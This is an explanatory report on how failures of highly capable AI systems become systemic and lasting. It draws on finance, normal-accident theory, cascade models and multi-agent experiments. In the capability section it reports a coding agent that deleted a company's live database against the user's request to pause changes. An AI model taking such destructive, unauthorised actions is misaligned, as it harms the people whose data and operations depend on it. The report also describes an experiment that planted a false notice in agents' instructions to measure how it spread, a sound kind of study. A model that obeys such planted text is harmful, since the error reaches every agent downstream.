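# Systemic and long-lasting costs of failures in highly capable AI systems

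## What makes a failure systemic and its costs lasting

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail when they give wrong output, act against their users' intent, or stop working. Most such failures waste one user's time or money. A few can do far more damage because many people depend on the same system or because the failure spreads to other systems. The damage can continue after engineers have fixed the fault. An AI failure is systemic when it impairs a whole sector or society, beyond the organisation where it began. Research on such failures borrows heavily from finance, where bank runs and market crashes forced economists to think about breakdowns of a whole system, and from the engineering of power grids and other infrastructure.

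How many people a failure hits at once is one question. How long their losses last is another, and the answers often come apart.

### Breadth and duration

Failures differ in how many people they harm and how long the harm lasts. A chatbot that gives a customer the wrong deadline for returning a coat harms one person, and a refund makes up for it. A one-day outage at a large cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet, stops work at thousands of organisations, but most are back to normal within the week. If a government agency bills people for debts they do not owe because its software miscalculated their income, the victims may be a small part of the population, but they can spend years on appeals and repayments. A financial crisis affects most of an economy through jobs, credit and house prices, and incomes can stay depressed long after the banks have reopened.

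| | Losses end within days | Losses last for years |
|---|---|---|
| **A limited group** | Chatbot error | Wrongful-debt scheme |
| **Much of society** | One-day cloud outage | Financial crisis |

The total cost of a failure is the number of people affected each day multiplied by the average loss per person that day, summed over every day the harm lasts. Duration therefore deserves as much attention as breadth. In a hypothetical comparison, an outage that stops ten million people for one day adds up to ten million person-days, while a debt scheme that traps 50,000 people for five years adds up to about 91 million. Severity, the depth of the harm to each person, is a third quantity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a chart that plots severity against scope, from harms that one person barely notices to harms that crush all future generations.

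A failure can last longer because it is widespread. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that brought down millions of Windows machines. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, note that someone had to attend to each machine by hand (they misdate the event to 2025). If N machines are down and the available technicians can fix r a day, recovery takes N/r days, so the same fault lasts longer the more machines it hits. CrowdStrike's update was not an AI failure, but the same arithmetic applies to any repair that needs scarce human labour. Other losses continue after the repair is finished. Economists call it hysteresis when a system does not return to its earlier path after the cause of a disturbance has gone.

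### Why private choices produce too much of this risk

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who chose the risk. Suppose a firm that supplies hospitals can save $100,000 a year by running its ordering on one AI provider with no backup. This adds a 1% yearly chance of a failure that would cost the firm $2 million and its hospitals $30 million. The firm's own expected loss is $20,000 a year, so it correctly concludes that going without a backup saves it money. The total expected loss is $320,000 a year, more than three times the saving, and the hospitals bear $300,000 of it.

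Using similar systems creates a less visible externality. Suppose ten hospitals each use scheduling software with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a day whether they run ten unrelated programs or share one. But the chance that all ten fail on the same day is one in 10^20 with unrelated programs and one in a hundred with a shared program. Ambulances can take patients from a hospital whose software is down to the other nine, but not if all ten are down. Each hospital may well be right about which program is best, but none has a reason to consider how its choice adds to the risk that all of them fail together.

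In banking, Cecchetti and colleagues trace excessive risk-taking partly to public safety nets, such as deposit insurance and emergency lending by central banks, and partly to limited liability, which caps owners' losses at what they invested. Owners keep the gains and pass on some of the losses, which makes crises more frequent and severe. Limited liability also protects AI companies and their customers, but deposit insurance has no real counterpart among AI users. For AI, Cecchetti and colleagues point to weak competition among providers, users who cannot verify what providers know about their own systems, and people who settle for an answer that looks good enough because they lack the time or knowledge to do better.

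Contracts and lawsuits could in principle make whoever chose the risk bear the losses, but the law on who is liable for an AI system's actions is unsettled. Existing AI rules in the EU and in American states mostly protect individuals, which Cecchetti and colleagues consider insufficient against most sources of systemic risk. In finance, the remedy is macroprudential policy, which regulates for the stability of the whole financial system instead of single firms. Cecchetti and colleagues also insist that the risks come from how firms and societies choose to deploy AI, not from the technology itself.

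### Five sources of systemic risk

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that oversees the stability of the financial system as a whole. They sort the sources of systemic risk into five groups, which come from finance, and then relate a list of AI features to those groups. The AI cases given here for each group are hypothetical, and some fit better than others.

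A bank has a liquidity mismatch when it lends money out for years while its depositors can withdraw at any moment. The mismatch does no harm while depositors ignore the bank's health, but once news makes them care, they withdraw together and the bank cannot pay. Such a run begins with a jump in information sensitivity, which is the degree to which people's willingness to rely on something depends on news about its quality. Something similar could happen to hospitals that let an AI system read routine scans and keep only a few radiologists, expecting doctors to take over whenever necessary. If a journal reported that the system misses one kind of tumour, every hospital would look for radiologists in the same week. Training a radiologist takes years, so there would be too few for all the hospitals to return to human readers at once, even though any one of them could have done so alone.

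Common exposure means that many parties face the same source of loss, so one event can harm them all without the harm spreading from one to another. Cecchetti and colleagues compare it to a biological system without diversity, which a single change in climate can destroy. Suppose forty cities check housing applications with the same foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which companies build many products. If the model misapplies a new rule on income, all forty cities turn away the same kind of eligible family, even if their housing offices have never exchanged a file. This condition, in which many decision-makers use the same model or models that err alike, is usually called monoculture. Herding is a related danger in which many actors make the same move at once and each move changes the conditions the others face. For example, navigation apps cause herding when they send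 every driver down the same side street.

Interconnectedness does require contact. A default in a chain of lenders hurts everyone further down the chain, while a default at the hub of a network hurts everyone connected to it. The hub is also a common exposure, as Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge, so the groups overlap. AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves, could pass on failures in the same way. A supermarket's agent might order ten times too much milk. The dairy's agent might then accept the order and cancel deliveries to schools, and the haulier's agent might reassign the trucks. A chain in which each failure causes further failures is called a cascade. How far it spreads depends on coupling, which is how directly and quickly trouble in one part of a system affects the others. A dairy manager who checked large orders each morning would loosen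 the coupling.

Substitutability is how easily users can switch to another supplier or method when one fails. Retail payments rely on Visa and Mastercard, and shops cannot quickly replace either. An ambulance dispatch centre that uses one company's model to transcribe and translate emergency calls could be in the same position. Rival models exist, but the centre may not have connected or tested one, and its contract with human interpreters may have lapsed.

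Leverage, the use of debt to fund assets, is the financial concept that applies least well to AI. A bank that holds five euros of assets for every euro of its own money loses all of that money when the assets fall by 20%. Banks borrow more when rising prices make borrowing look safe, and falling prices push them all to sell at once. This tendency to exaggerate booms and busts is called procyclicality. AI users owe no such debt. The nearest equivalent may be a software firm whose engineers accept five times as much AI-written code as they could rewrite themselves in the same period. If more than 20% of that code proves faulty, the engineers can't keep up with the repairs. Until then, each quarter without trouble gives managers a reason to raise the ratio. But financial leverage is so destructive largely because creditors can force a borrower to act on a particular day, and the software firm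 has no such creditor.

### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

Economists, EU lawmakers and AI scientists use "systemic risk" to mean different things. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collects the standard definitions from finance. Kaufman and Scott contrast the breakdown of an entire system with that of its parts. Schwarcz describes an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Neither definition depends on how advanced any component is.

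According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to interests such as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale from the model to the products that depend on it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and it sets extra duties for models with systemic risk.

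Hacker and colleagues think the Act's definition of systemic risk gets the concept wrong. It could exclude a modest model that could do great damage deep inside critical infrastructure, yet include a huge model that few organisations use. A model can also drop out of the class when newer ones overtake it, though its users and dangers have not changed. They accept that lawmakers may have good practical reasons to regulate only some models, such as drawing a clear line or reducing the burden on small firms, but they object to building this choice into the meaning of the term. Carey (2025) similarly argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible yet uncertain legal category.

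*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and the report examines two of them, effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Under this scheme, a model error that paralysed a country's hospitals would presumably count as a malfunction, and mass unemployment as a systemic risk.

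From here on, this report uses "systemic" in the financial sense, extended to any sector. Hacker and colleagues draw four criteria from the older literature. Two of them, the size of the damage and its possible irreversibility, match the scales above. The other two are harm to a group that exceeds the sum of harms to its members, as with the ten hospitals, and complexity that lets problems spread in ways nobody can fully predict.

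Counting only failures leaves out much of what people fear from AI. Grey and Segerie include concentration of power and mass unemployment among the systemic risks, and note that such risks can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. For example, a company that replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot that works has caused social harm without a failure. A rough test for whether a harm comes from a failure is whether it would disappear if the system had done what its users meant it to do. By this test, wrongful debts count, but layoffs and fraud with a cloned voice do not, because in both of those cases the system did what its users intended.

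Two cases are hard to classify with the test. In the traffic jam, each app gave defensible advice, but the result was one no driver wanted, so it makes sense to count the jam as a failure of the system. Lost skills are harder to classify, because a clerk can lose the ability to assess a claim without AI while the AI still works well. That loss becomes a cost of failure only when the AI stops working and nobody can take over.

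### What high capability changes

People delegate more to a system that works well. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes a shift from systems that answer questions, to systems that support decisions such as diagnosis and production scheduling, to agents that fill in forms, run code and start workflows themselves.

The number of people involved is already very large. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, up from more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. The true number of people is probably somewhat lower, since one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital notes in *OpenAI questioned over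 number of ChatGPT users*. OpenAI has also said that its models reach more than two million businesses, CTV News reported in July.

Estimates of business AI use vary by survey. The World Internet Conference cites a mid-2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, in which nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Official EU statistics, which are older and include firms with as few as ten employees, give much lower figures. An average of 13% of non-financial companies reported using AI in 2024, up from 8% a year earlier, though by 2025 the share had passed 40% in information and communication and in professional and technical services. These figures measure contact with AI, so they give a rough upper limit on how many people a failure could reach. They are a poor guide to how badly it would hurt those people, since someone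 who asks a chatbot for recipes can do without it for a week.

Better systems also fail less often, which may offset some of the risk from added reliance. Expected loss is the failure rate multiplied by the damage from each failure. If the rate halves but heavier reliance makes each failure four times as damaging, expected loss doubles, though it falls if reliance grows more slowly than reliability. Cecchetti and colleagues worry that expected loss will rise, because good results in calm times encourage users to trust AI with tasks on which nobody has tested it.

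A capable general-purpose model also fills many roles, so a flaw in it can cause harm in more areas than a flaw in older software built only to rank job applicants. Hacker and colleagues describe how biased output from one leading language model could distort hiring, lending and the moderation of online posts at the same time, because hundreds of applications can be built on it.

Bengio and colleagues warn that agents, because they act autonomously, make it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. Agents can also act faster than people can review their actions. If an agent takes one action a second and a reviewer needs thirty seconds to judge each one, the reviewer can check only one in thirty. The World Internet Conference recounts that in July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database although the user had asked it to pause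 code changes. The platform then hurried to separate the databases that developers use for testing from the ones that businesses run on. This was a narrow failure at one company, and its breadth depended on what the agent could reach and who else relied on that database.

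## How one failure spreads through connected systems

A failure spreads when other systems rely on the failed part, or act on its output, before anyone corrects it. Direct evidence of this in AI comes mostly from laboratory experiments from 2025 and 2026, so the argument still depends heavily on older theory about nuclear plants, power grids and banks.

### Normal accidents

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after several small faults combined. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room went out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They then cut back the emergency cooling because another instrument suggested that the system held too much water.

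The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how a system is organised, even if they are rare. Two properties make them likely. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that there is no slack between one event and the next. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because staff can leave a timetabling error for a few days before fixing it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because its operators can predict the effects of rising water.

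Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage complexity and tight coupling at once. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, but a tightly coupled one needs strict central procedures because there is no time to improvise. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few disasters. They called these high-reliability organisations, and their examples included air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier's flight deck, crews follow rank in routine work, but in an emergency authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly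 and report their own small mistakes. If the Berkeley group was right, an organisation can combine central discipline with local improvisation after all.

The dispute never fully ended. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, examined the safety record of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a series of close calls in what had looked like a success. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, by contrast, criticized Perrow, arguing that poor management explained even Three Mile Island. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, and the lesson never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because thirty safe years do not contradict a prediction that disaster will come eventually. The two properties it identifies, complexity and tight coupling, are more useful than its prediction because designers can change them.

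### Does the theory fit AI?

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many AI systems are both hard to understand and too fast for a supervisor to stop. Because machine-learning models are opaque, it may be unclear after a failure whether a faulty sensor, biased training data or an attacker caused it. Monitoring software and automatic cut-offs can also fail without anyone noticing, and operators who trust them may take more risks.

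Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence accidents waiting to happen?*, agree about complexity but expect much of the tight coupling to come later, as algorithms become common enough to interact directly. They consider a normal accident only a matter of time but give no date, so their forecast is as hard to refute as Perrow's.

Maas's exceptions may be more helpful. When a court uses an algorithm to advise on sentencing, people have to read the advice and act on it, which takes time and gives them a chance to notice a pattern of errors. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved also has an interest in safety and some reason to share lessons. Neither safeguard works well in a contest such as a cyberattack, because the slower side loses.

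High-reliability methods may be harder to apply to AI than to aircraft carriers, because they depend on learning from near misses. Maas notes that people may not recognize a near miss in an AI system. If a bank's model almost approves a fraudulent loan, the bank sees only a correct refusal, whereas a deck crew can see when a plane almost misses the arresting wire. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), Williams and Yampolskiy draw on both schools and recommend studying the properties of the system around an accident instead of looking for a single root cause.

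### When a cascade stops by itself

Perrow's theory does not predict how far a given failure will spread. The simplest model that does is the branching model, in which each failure causes R further failures on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, counting the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The expected total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. Small changes in R therefore matter most when R is close to 1. Cutting R from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the total from 10 to 5, but cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the total only from 2 to about 1.7.

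Cascades also vary widely around the average. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent rare events. At R = 0.9, about 41% of initial failures cause nothing else, yet the standard deviation of the total number of failures is 30, three times the mean. A company could therefore see many harmless incidents and still be close to the threshold. Above R = 1, a cascade either dies out early by chance or grows until few systems are left that can fail. At R = 1.5, the chance that it dies out is about 42%.

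The branching model assumes that one failed neighbour can be enough to make the next part fail. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts instead assumed that each part of a network fails once the fraction of its neighbours that have failed reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 18%, a part with five neighbours fails when one of them does, since one in five is 20%, but a part with six neighbours fails only after two have failed.

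More links therefore give a failure more routes to spread but also make each node harder to topple. On a random network with this threshold, R at the start of a cascade is about 0.8 if nodes average 0.8 links, 1.7 if they average four, and 0.6 if they average seven. A single failure can start a large cascade only when the average is between about 1 and 5.8 links. Near the upper limit, large cascades are rare but take down almost the whole network, so a long period without one is weak evidence that the network is safe.

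### Networks that depend on each other

During a blackout in Italy in September 2003, failing power stations disabled parts of the communications network, which disabled more power stations. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) models this kind of loop by pairing each node in one random network with a node in another. A node fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network.

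A single random network with an average of k links per node keeps a large connected core as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial damage. At k = 4, this critical fraction is 0.25, so the network can lose almost 75% of its nodes. For two networks that depend fully on each other, the critical fraction is about 2.46/k, or 0.61 at k = 4, so losing about 39% of the nodes in one network destroys both. The collapse is also sudden, with about 31% of the nodes still working together just above the critical point and essentially none just below it.

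This result depends on every node relying completely on its partner. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in the same year that the collapse becomes gradual when few enough nodes depend on the other network. A hospital has this kind of partial independence if it can still take blood orders on paper when its AI scheduler fails.

Financial losses spread differently, because several creditors can share a loss. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi proved that dense links between banks absorb small shocks but spread large ones. Suppose ten firms can each absorb a loss of €10 million, and one fails with €45 million of unpaid debts. If it owes equal amounts to the other nine, each loses €5 million and survives. If the firms instead form a line in which each owes only the next, four more fail before a fifth can absorb the remaining loss.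 If the unpaid debts are €180 million, each of the nine creditors in the dense network loses €20 million and fails. If the ten firms had formed two separate groups of five, the failure would not have reached the other group.

Errors in AI systems are copied rather than divided among recipients. If an agent sends a false figure to ten others, each receives the whole error, so dense links may lose the advantage they have when losses are divided, even for small shocks. Extra links help only if they carry independent information that lets the recipients notice the mistake.

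### The 2003 North American blackout

The best-documented cascade of this kind began in Ohio on 14 August 2003. A joint US and Canadian task force reconstructed it in a report the following year. The trouble built up slowly:

- **13:31.** A generating unit near Cleveland shut down, which left the area more dependent on imported power.
- **14:14.** The alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, the local utility, stopped working. The operators did not know.
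- **14:41 and 14:54.** The server that ran the alarms failed, followed by its backup. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 but did not check with the operators that the alarms worked.
- **15:05 to 15:41.** Three major transmission lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines around Akron began to fail.
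- **16:05.** Another major line, Sammis–Star, disconnected because a protective device mistook the heavy load for a short circuit.

After that, the cascade took about seven minutes. More than 500 generating units shut down, and about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. Parts of the United States had no power for up to four days.

Perrow's theory fits much of this, because equipment meant to protect a line helped spread the failure and the operators could not see what was happening. But the utility had also let trees grow too close to its lines, which fits Hopkins's view that bad management causes many supposedly normal accidents.

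The operators had an hour to act between the first loss of a major line and the loss of Sammis–Star. The task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost, could have prevented the wider blackout. But without alarms, the operators did not know that a cascade had begun.

The event also shows a limit of the simpler network models, in which failures spread only between neighbours. When a line fails, its current shifts at once to every other available path, so the next line to fail may be far away. These models can therefore misidentify the weak spots.

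The alarm software was not AI, but the case suggests that an AI system monitoring other systems could cause widespread harm by failing to send alerts, even if it never gave a wrong instruction.

### How an error passes between AI agents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical manufacturer with four AI agents. The first forecasts demand and misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The second orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices. The third rearranges the factory's schedule, and the fourth books trucks and warehouses in three states. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions.

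The last three agents do their jobs correctly on a false premise. A human buyer might have asked why orders had risen tenfold, but Reid and colleagues think that agents built on language models usually accept such input without question. They add that these models have uneven abilities, so an agent that analyses markets well can still misread a simple chart, and its good work elsewhere gives no sign that it will.

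In a group of agents, R is roughly the number of agents that use an output multiplied by the chance that each accepts an error in it. If four agents read a false figure and each has a 30% chance of accepting it, R is 1.2. A check that catches half of the errors lowers R to 0.6 and the expected total to 2.5. In a chain, only one agent reads each output, so R cannot exceed 1, but an error can still travel far. If each agent has a 90% chance of passing it on, the error has a 59% chance of surviving five handovers.

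R rises when agents tend to agree with one another or when no agent has the job of challenging claims. A checker built on the same model as the other agents may also miss the same errors.

Reid and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that a single organisation controls. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, covers the wider problem and sorts failures by the agents' incentives. Agents with a common goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that people want to compete may collude. The report lists seven risk factors, which are information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent group behaviour, and security weaknesses. The spread of errors falls under network effects and can happen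 without conflict or bad intent. It is harder to stop when the agents belong to different companies, because there may be no one who can see or redesign the whole network.

### What the experiments measured

Two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether errors grow or shrink as agents pass them on. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six common frameworks they tested for building groups of agents, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some groups that included a reviewer.

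Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked models' own mistakes, rather than planted ones, in the main experiment of *Hallucination Cascade*. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, and gave each agent the original question and all earlier answers. A score for unsupported claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.41 to 0.35 in two-agent chains and from 0.42 to 0.27 in three-agent chains. Of the claims they traced from one agent to the next, 54.6% improved and 7.3% became worse. But later agents also deleted or distorted some correct claims, and factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 78.9% to 76.9%.

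The design of this experiment weakens its main result. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first position, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the average for third position, so the models seem to have worked in a fixed order, with LLaMA always last in the longer chains. Much of the improvement may come from ending with a model that makes fewer unsupported claims, not from passing answers along.

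Both results can still be true. A model can use its own knowledge to catch a mistake about photosynthesis, but it can't independently check a company's notice about the company's own data. Xie and colleagues also put the notice in an agent's instructions, which models normally follow. A model is probably much more likely to accept an error when it has no other evidence to check it against.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it enters. Xie and colleagues tested two frameworks in which a central agent directs the others. An error planted in the central agent reached the whole group in both frameworks, while an error planted in a worker agent reached only 9.7% of the group in one and 15.9% in the other.

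They summarise such effects in a threshold similar to the R of the branching model:

R ≈ βρ/δ

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts an error from one exposure, δ is the chance that it drops the error in a given round, and ρ measures how densely the agents are linked. If all n agents read one another, ρ is n − 1. For such groups, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With five agents, R is about 59, but only because an agent would keep the error for an average of forty rounds, which is longer than many jobs last. The formula also fails for a one-way chain, which has no loops, so ρ and R are both zero no matter how readily the agents pass the error on.

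An agent can adopt a false claim without making the group's final answer wrong. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of agent team, built on three Qwen models, on questions that require facts from several documents. A factual error given to one agent lowered the accuracy of the final answers by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. The other agents still had correct information to set against it. The same error given to every agent that read the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points. In the worst case they highlight, accuracy fell from 38% to 8%. The larger loss is closer to common exposure than to a cascade, because the error did not have to spread from one agent to another.

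Yu and colleagues then measured how each agent responds to errors and combined these responses along the team's connections to predict how strongly errors would spread in different situations. The predicted ranking of situations had an average correlation of 0.84 with the observed ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored the steps in between. The method was less reliable at predicting the size of the effect. It was also useful for repair. When the researchers disabled some agents' roles and then restored only the agent the method identified, accuracy rose from 17% to 31%, close to the intact team's 32%.

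*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of task, model and design, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reports that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. But those figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The independent agents never read one another's work, so the 17.2 figure cannot describe an error that passed between them.

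The type of task made a bigger difference. On a financial analysis test, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a Minecraft planning test, the same kind of team lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%, because the team split a short sequence of steps into unnecessary jobs.

More capable models may not solve the problem. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models reached near-total agreement and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. One proposed reason is that better models write more persuasive explanations. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the largest model was the most accurate before anyone planted errors, but its teams lost 21 to 33 points when all agents received the same error. All of these experiments used models weaker than the best of late 2026 and tasks with no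 real-world consequences, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors would cause serious losses in practice.

### What the network models leave out

In the branching model, Watts's model and the model of dependent networks, a failed part stays failed. Real organisations repair things, so the outcome can depend on whether failures spread faster than people fix them. If each failed part causes another failure every four hours and people fix each part in two hours on average, R is 0.5 and the failures die out. If each failed part instead causes another every minute, the same repair time gives an R of 120.

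Repair crews also have limited capacity, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. Suppose a company's crew can fix ten failed systems an hour, and each failed system causes another failure every two hours on average. Once more than 20 systems are down, new failures arrive faster than the crew can fix them. The company might handle dozens of small incidents well and then lose control of one that was only slightly larger. This is a strong reason to act early, even on incomplete information.

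Besides repairing a failed part, people can disconnect it, switch to another method or ask for help. Models of how failures spread tend to overestimate the damage when they leave out these responses. They can also underestimate it, because people under pressure can make things worse, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the cooling.

When AI agents have acted on an error, correcting it often doesn't undo what they did. In the example by Reid and colleagues, the rush orders and truck bookings remain even if the manufacturer fixes its forecast. Someone has to find every decision that relied on the false number and reverse those that can still be reversed. Xie and colleagues built a filter that records where each claim came from and checks claims before they reach the next agent. It prevented the final spread of errors in at least 89% of their test runs. Its records can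 also help people trace an error afterwards, but not cancel an order that a supplier has already shipped.

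## Errors that different AI models share

Two AI systems that never exchange data can still make the same mistake, for example because they were trained on the same text or use the same foundation model. Such shared errors weaken the common safeguard of consulting several sources and trusting that their mistakes will partly cancel out.

### How correlation defeats averaging

Suppose N forecasters each estimate next winter's demand for flu vaccine, and a health ministry averages their estimates. Each forecaster's error has variance σ², a measure of its typical squared size. Any two errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the summed errors contains N variance terms, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) covariance terms, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

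σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

Adding forecasters reduces only the part of the average's error variance that comes from their independent errors. If each forecaster's error has variance σ², averaging 100 independent forecasters cuts the variance to 0.01σ². If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.505σ², about what two independent forecasters would achieve, and adding more forecasters can't bring it below 0.5σ². Averaging also doesn't remove a shared bias, so if every estimate is 10% too low, the average is too.

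When institutions act separately, nobody averages their decisions, and the harm from shared errors depends on how damage grows with the number of failures. For the ten hospitals in the earlier example, each with a 1% daily chance of a software failure, sharing a program leaves the expected number of failures at 0.1 a day. But expected damage rises if it is proportional to the square of the number that fail, as it might be because the hospitals back one another up. With unrelated programs, the number of failures has a variance of 10 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.099, so its expected square is 0.099 + 0.1² = 0.109. With one shared program, all ten fail on 1% of days, so the expected square is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Expected damage is then about nine times higher than with unrelated programs, and it would still be about five times higher if the correlation between failures were only 0.5.

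For some other kinds of damage, a shared program is better than unrelated ones. If the main cost is a fixed fee for an emergency repair team on any day with a failure, ten unrelated programs incur it on 9.6% of days and a shared program on 1%. Monoculture is therefore worse only if damage rises faster than the number of failures. That is plausible for hospitals that back one another up, but not for ten shops whose chatbots misquote the same delivery time.

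### When a better algorithm leads to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can do harm even when no shock hits all its users at once. In the paper's model, two firms hire in random order, each choosing one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

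If two firms rank candidates with the same algorithm and it overrates someone, the firm that chooses first may hire that person, and the other firm then takes the next name from the same flawed list. An independent ranking would have given the second firm new information. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under two fairly mild conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt. Yet they would hire better people on average if both kept their recruiters. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice is still better on average than its runner-up. The second is that a firm choosing later does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

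A small example shows how this works. Three candidates are worth €200,000, €100,000 and nothing to either firm. Recruiters put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. Mistakes follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The expected value of a firm's hire is then:

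| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses recruiters** | €124,100 | €122,900 |
| **Firm uses algorithm** | €127,700 | €123,600 |

Whatever its rival does, each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, but when both choose it, both end up about 0.5% worse off than if neither had. This small loss disappears once the algorithm ranks the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time.

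Later work also suggests that the losses are limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market where firms can take shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) report a bound from related research, which guarantees that firms choosing freely achieve at least half of the best possible total. Losing half would be serious, but they add that the loss can be much smaller outside contrived cases.

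Hedden and Raghavan accept that many independent evaluators together have more information than a single evaluator of the same quality. But they point out that real recruiters and algorithms make correlated errors too, and that a single algorithm could pool everyone's information. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ensemble that averaged all the firms' estimates produced the best hires. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. They concede that such an ensemble may be impractical, because someone would have to collect every evaluator's judgment of every candidate.

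Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that monoculture discourages exploration. A hiring platform that always shows the candidates who look best today may never discover that it underrated someone. The two proved that when everyone picks whichever of two options has done better so far, several groups that learn separately are eventually more likely to identify the better option than one group that shares all its data. In practice, large platforms deliberately run experiments, and firms have to try different candidates because they cannot all hire the same person. In a simulation that included this hiring limit, separate algorithms still did better than an ordinary shared one, but a pooled ensemble matched or beat the separate algorithms.

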